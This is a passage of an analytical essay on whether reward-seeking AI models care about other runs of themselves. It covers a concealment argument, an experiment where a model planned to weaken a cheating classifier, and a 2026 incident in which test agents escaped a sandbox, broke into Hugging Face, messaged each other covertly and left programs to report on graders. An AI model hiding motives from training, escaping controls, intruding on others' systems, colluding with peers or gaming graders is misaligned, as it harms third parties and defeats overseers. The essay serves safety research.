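Language models may be predisposed toward the wider motive. Their training text usually refers to an AI in the singular, by its model name, as if all its runs were one thing. Developers then train the model to show the same character in every conversation, and Anthropic's constitution for Claude aims to give it a stable sense of identity. If this training comes before most of the reinforcement learning, a model that starts to pursue "my reward" may treat "my" as covering every run of its weights, or even everything called Claude.

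As with the choice between one point and ten, training works against the wider motive only if helping other runs lowers the current run's reward. Training on confessions meets this condition if a model that wants to protect later runs hides a trick that an honest report would expose. Shared programming projects would also meet it if each run earned reward only for its own part and lost time by helping with another. Attempts to corrupt a grader for the benefit of later runs would meet it too, because they waste effort now and may draw a penalty.

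Where training does impose such penalties, the wider motive might survive because the model hides it. Suppose that each act of help takes 0.5 points from this run and gives another run 1, and that training offers 100 chances to help and deployment 10,000. Helping throughout training gains 50 points overall, but if training then removes the motive, the model loses the 5,000 points it could have gained in deployment. A model that cares about all its runs and understands this will refuse to help during training, so its behavior there will be identical to that of a model that cares about only one run.

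According to the essay, near-future models probably won't hide like this very well. The two motives differ mainly in which runs count as "self", so a small change to the weights might turn one into the other before the model learns to conceal anything. A model that wants reward for other runs would also face constant temptation in training and could give itself away whenever it encountered another run, whereas a model that wanted paperclips would have no chance to make any.

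Other considerations make concealment more likely. Developers tend to discard models that misbehave visibly, and a model that cares only about its current episode has no reason to hide misbehaviour, because it doesn't care whether it is deployed. A model that already studies its graders also has much of the knowledge it would need to hide. An on-episode reward-seeker could also acquire a motive that extends beyond the episode after deployment, from notes that other runs leave for it.

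For near-future reward-seeking models, the essay's authors tentatively give these credences:

- 55% to on-episode reward-seeking
- 20% to beyond-episode reward-seeking without concealment
- 25% to beyond-episode reward-seeking with concealment

These numbers are judgements, not experimental results, and they apply only if the model seeks reward. Even people who consider the narrow motive the most likely of the three think there is a 45% chance that a reward-seeking model's concern extends past its episode.

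The essay mentions two observations of real models. In the first, researchers trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward, then asked it to write instructions for a classifier that would detect such exploitation. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without anyone noticing. The classifier would never judge that run, so a model that cared only about its own reward had nothing to gain. But training the model to cheat may have taught it a general habit of undermining graders, without making it care about the runs that would benefit. The evidence that it cared about other runs would be stronger if it had also given up reward by writing a bad classifier.

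In the second, Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally expressed concern about a conversation ending, which suggests that it partly identifies with the single run. This is weaker evidence, because people write about endings with regret and a model trained on their writing may do the same. Identity also doesn't determine what an agent cares about. A parent identifies with one body and still makes sacrifices for a child, and a model could likewise use "I" for one conversation while working to raise the scores of other conversations.

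### An intrusion in pursuit of a test score

An accident in July 2026 provided much richer evidence. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, the models got around the controls that isolated them from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

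OpenAI's initial report, quoted in SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, described the models as "hyperfocused" on "a rather narrow testing goal". They were looking for a way to pass the test, and many had tasks that were probably impossible to solve as intended.

OpenAI's fuller account in August, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that most of the agents already had the correct answer through a shortcut. They believed the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept looking for a way to satisfy or fool that check. The real grader made no such check, and the intrusion did not improve their scores. As in the experiment with o3, the agents acted on what they believed about the grader.

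The safety argument for the Monday oracle assumes that escaping would benefit the oracle only after 17:00. These agents expected escape to help them before grading, and many had days to try. An agent therefore needed no goal beyond its current episode to do real harm to another company.

### Did the runs care about one another?

OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the intrusion. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which analysed about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is Redwood Research's chief scientist.

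Some agents did things that could only help others. Shortly before their runs ended, some set up small programs that would run after they had submitted their answers and stopped, and would report how the grader worked. This could break their own grading, and they would never see the results. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make their own tasks impossible to pass. Wijk and colleagues also saw little sign of free-riding, which in theory should be a major obstacle to cooperation among many runs.

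Agents joined the intrusion more often out of interest in the grader than out of concern for others. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several labels for each. The model labelled 97 as interested in the grader and 21 as wanting to help peers, strengthen the group or return favours. The investigators did not have time to check these labels closely.

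Many of the volunteers also expected to lose little by their sacrifice, because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the answer. One agent with plenty of time left hesitated to end its run for the group's benefit, then reasoned "Our own utility maybe already near zero" and agreed. The agent that had first proposed the reporting programs removed its own program minutes before submitting, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

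A small concern for other runs could explain both choices. Suppose a piece of information would raise the scores of 200 other runs by 0.1 each, or 20 points in total. An agent that gives other runs' scores a weight of 0.005 values this gain as much as 0.1 points of its own score. It helps if it has 0.02 of its own expected score left to lose, and refuses if it has 0.2. So the volunteers' behaviour doesn't show that they valued other runs as much as themselves. But even a weight this small would invalidate a safety argument that depends on the weight being zero.

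The help has several possible explanations besides a wider sense of self:

- **Exchange.** An agent might share discoveries because others could help it in return before its run ended. This can't explain reports that arrive after the agent has stopped.
- **Habit.** OpenAI trains models to work in teams on some tasks, and believes that the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from this training.
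- **Obedience.** Agents took on goals and assignments from one another. One reluctant volunteer reasoned that it should obey the group.
- **Superrational cooperation.** The same volunteer later appealed to fairness, which is at best a hint that it expected similar agents to choose alike.

The transcripts don't show which of these mattered most. The reasoning that Wijk and colleagues quote refers to "peers" and the "collective", and about 5% of the agents involved were runs of a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the group they were helping was not simply every run of the same weights. OpenAI also reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and pursued whatever might be useful to the group, which is hard to explain if they were motivated only by their own run's score.

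OpenAI's explanation also complicates the essay's prediction that contact between episodes favours the narrow motive. That prediction assumes each run earns its own reward. If several agents share a reward, helping one another raises it, and on Mallen's definition they belong to the same episode. Training would then reinforce cooperation that might carry over to runs with separate rewards. Contact between runs in training could therefore push a model towards or away from the narrow motive, depending on how developers divide the reward.

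There was little evidence that the agents had the wider motive and were hiding it. They worked hard to disguise their actions from the automated grader they expected, but Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak reasoning about evading people. A model protecting a long-term goal from retraining should worry most about people, because they decide what to retrain. However, the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the transcripts, and they acknowledge that it may have missed deception or misled them.

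### What the incident says about risk

Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that the incident was less about models "going rogue" than about the controls around them. On this view, a system that pursues a goal will use any route its environment allows, so developers should place the limits outside the system's own reasoning. OpenAI also plans stronger isolation, but it calls the incident a "warning shot" and is tightening its alignment requirements too.

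In July, some safety researchers accepted that the models seemed to be pursuing only a score, but still considered this dangerous. A more capable model might find that the surest way to a high score was to take control from the people who grade it, and it would then have the same reason to do so as these agents had to break into Hugging Face. This is the stronger position, because better controls help only until a model can get past them, and these models had already got past those of two companies. But a model with such narrow motives would still be easier to manage, since it would have no reason to sabotage safety work that takes effect after its episode.

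Those researchers also wanted to know whether the same model would have reported the agents or covered for them if developers had used it as a monitor. A run that optimizes only its own reward should report another run's misconduct if it earns reward for doing so, while a run that also acts to benefit its peers might stay silent. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting people, and none in which an agent tried. But nobody had offered the agents a reward for reporting, so their silence fits either motive. Developers could get better evidence by giving the model transcripts of known misconduct by its own copies and by unrelated models, rewarding accurate reports, and comparing how often it reports each group.
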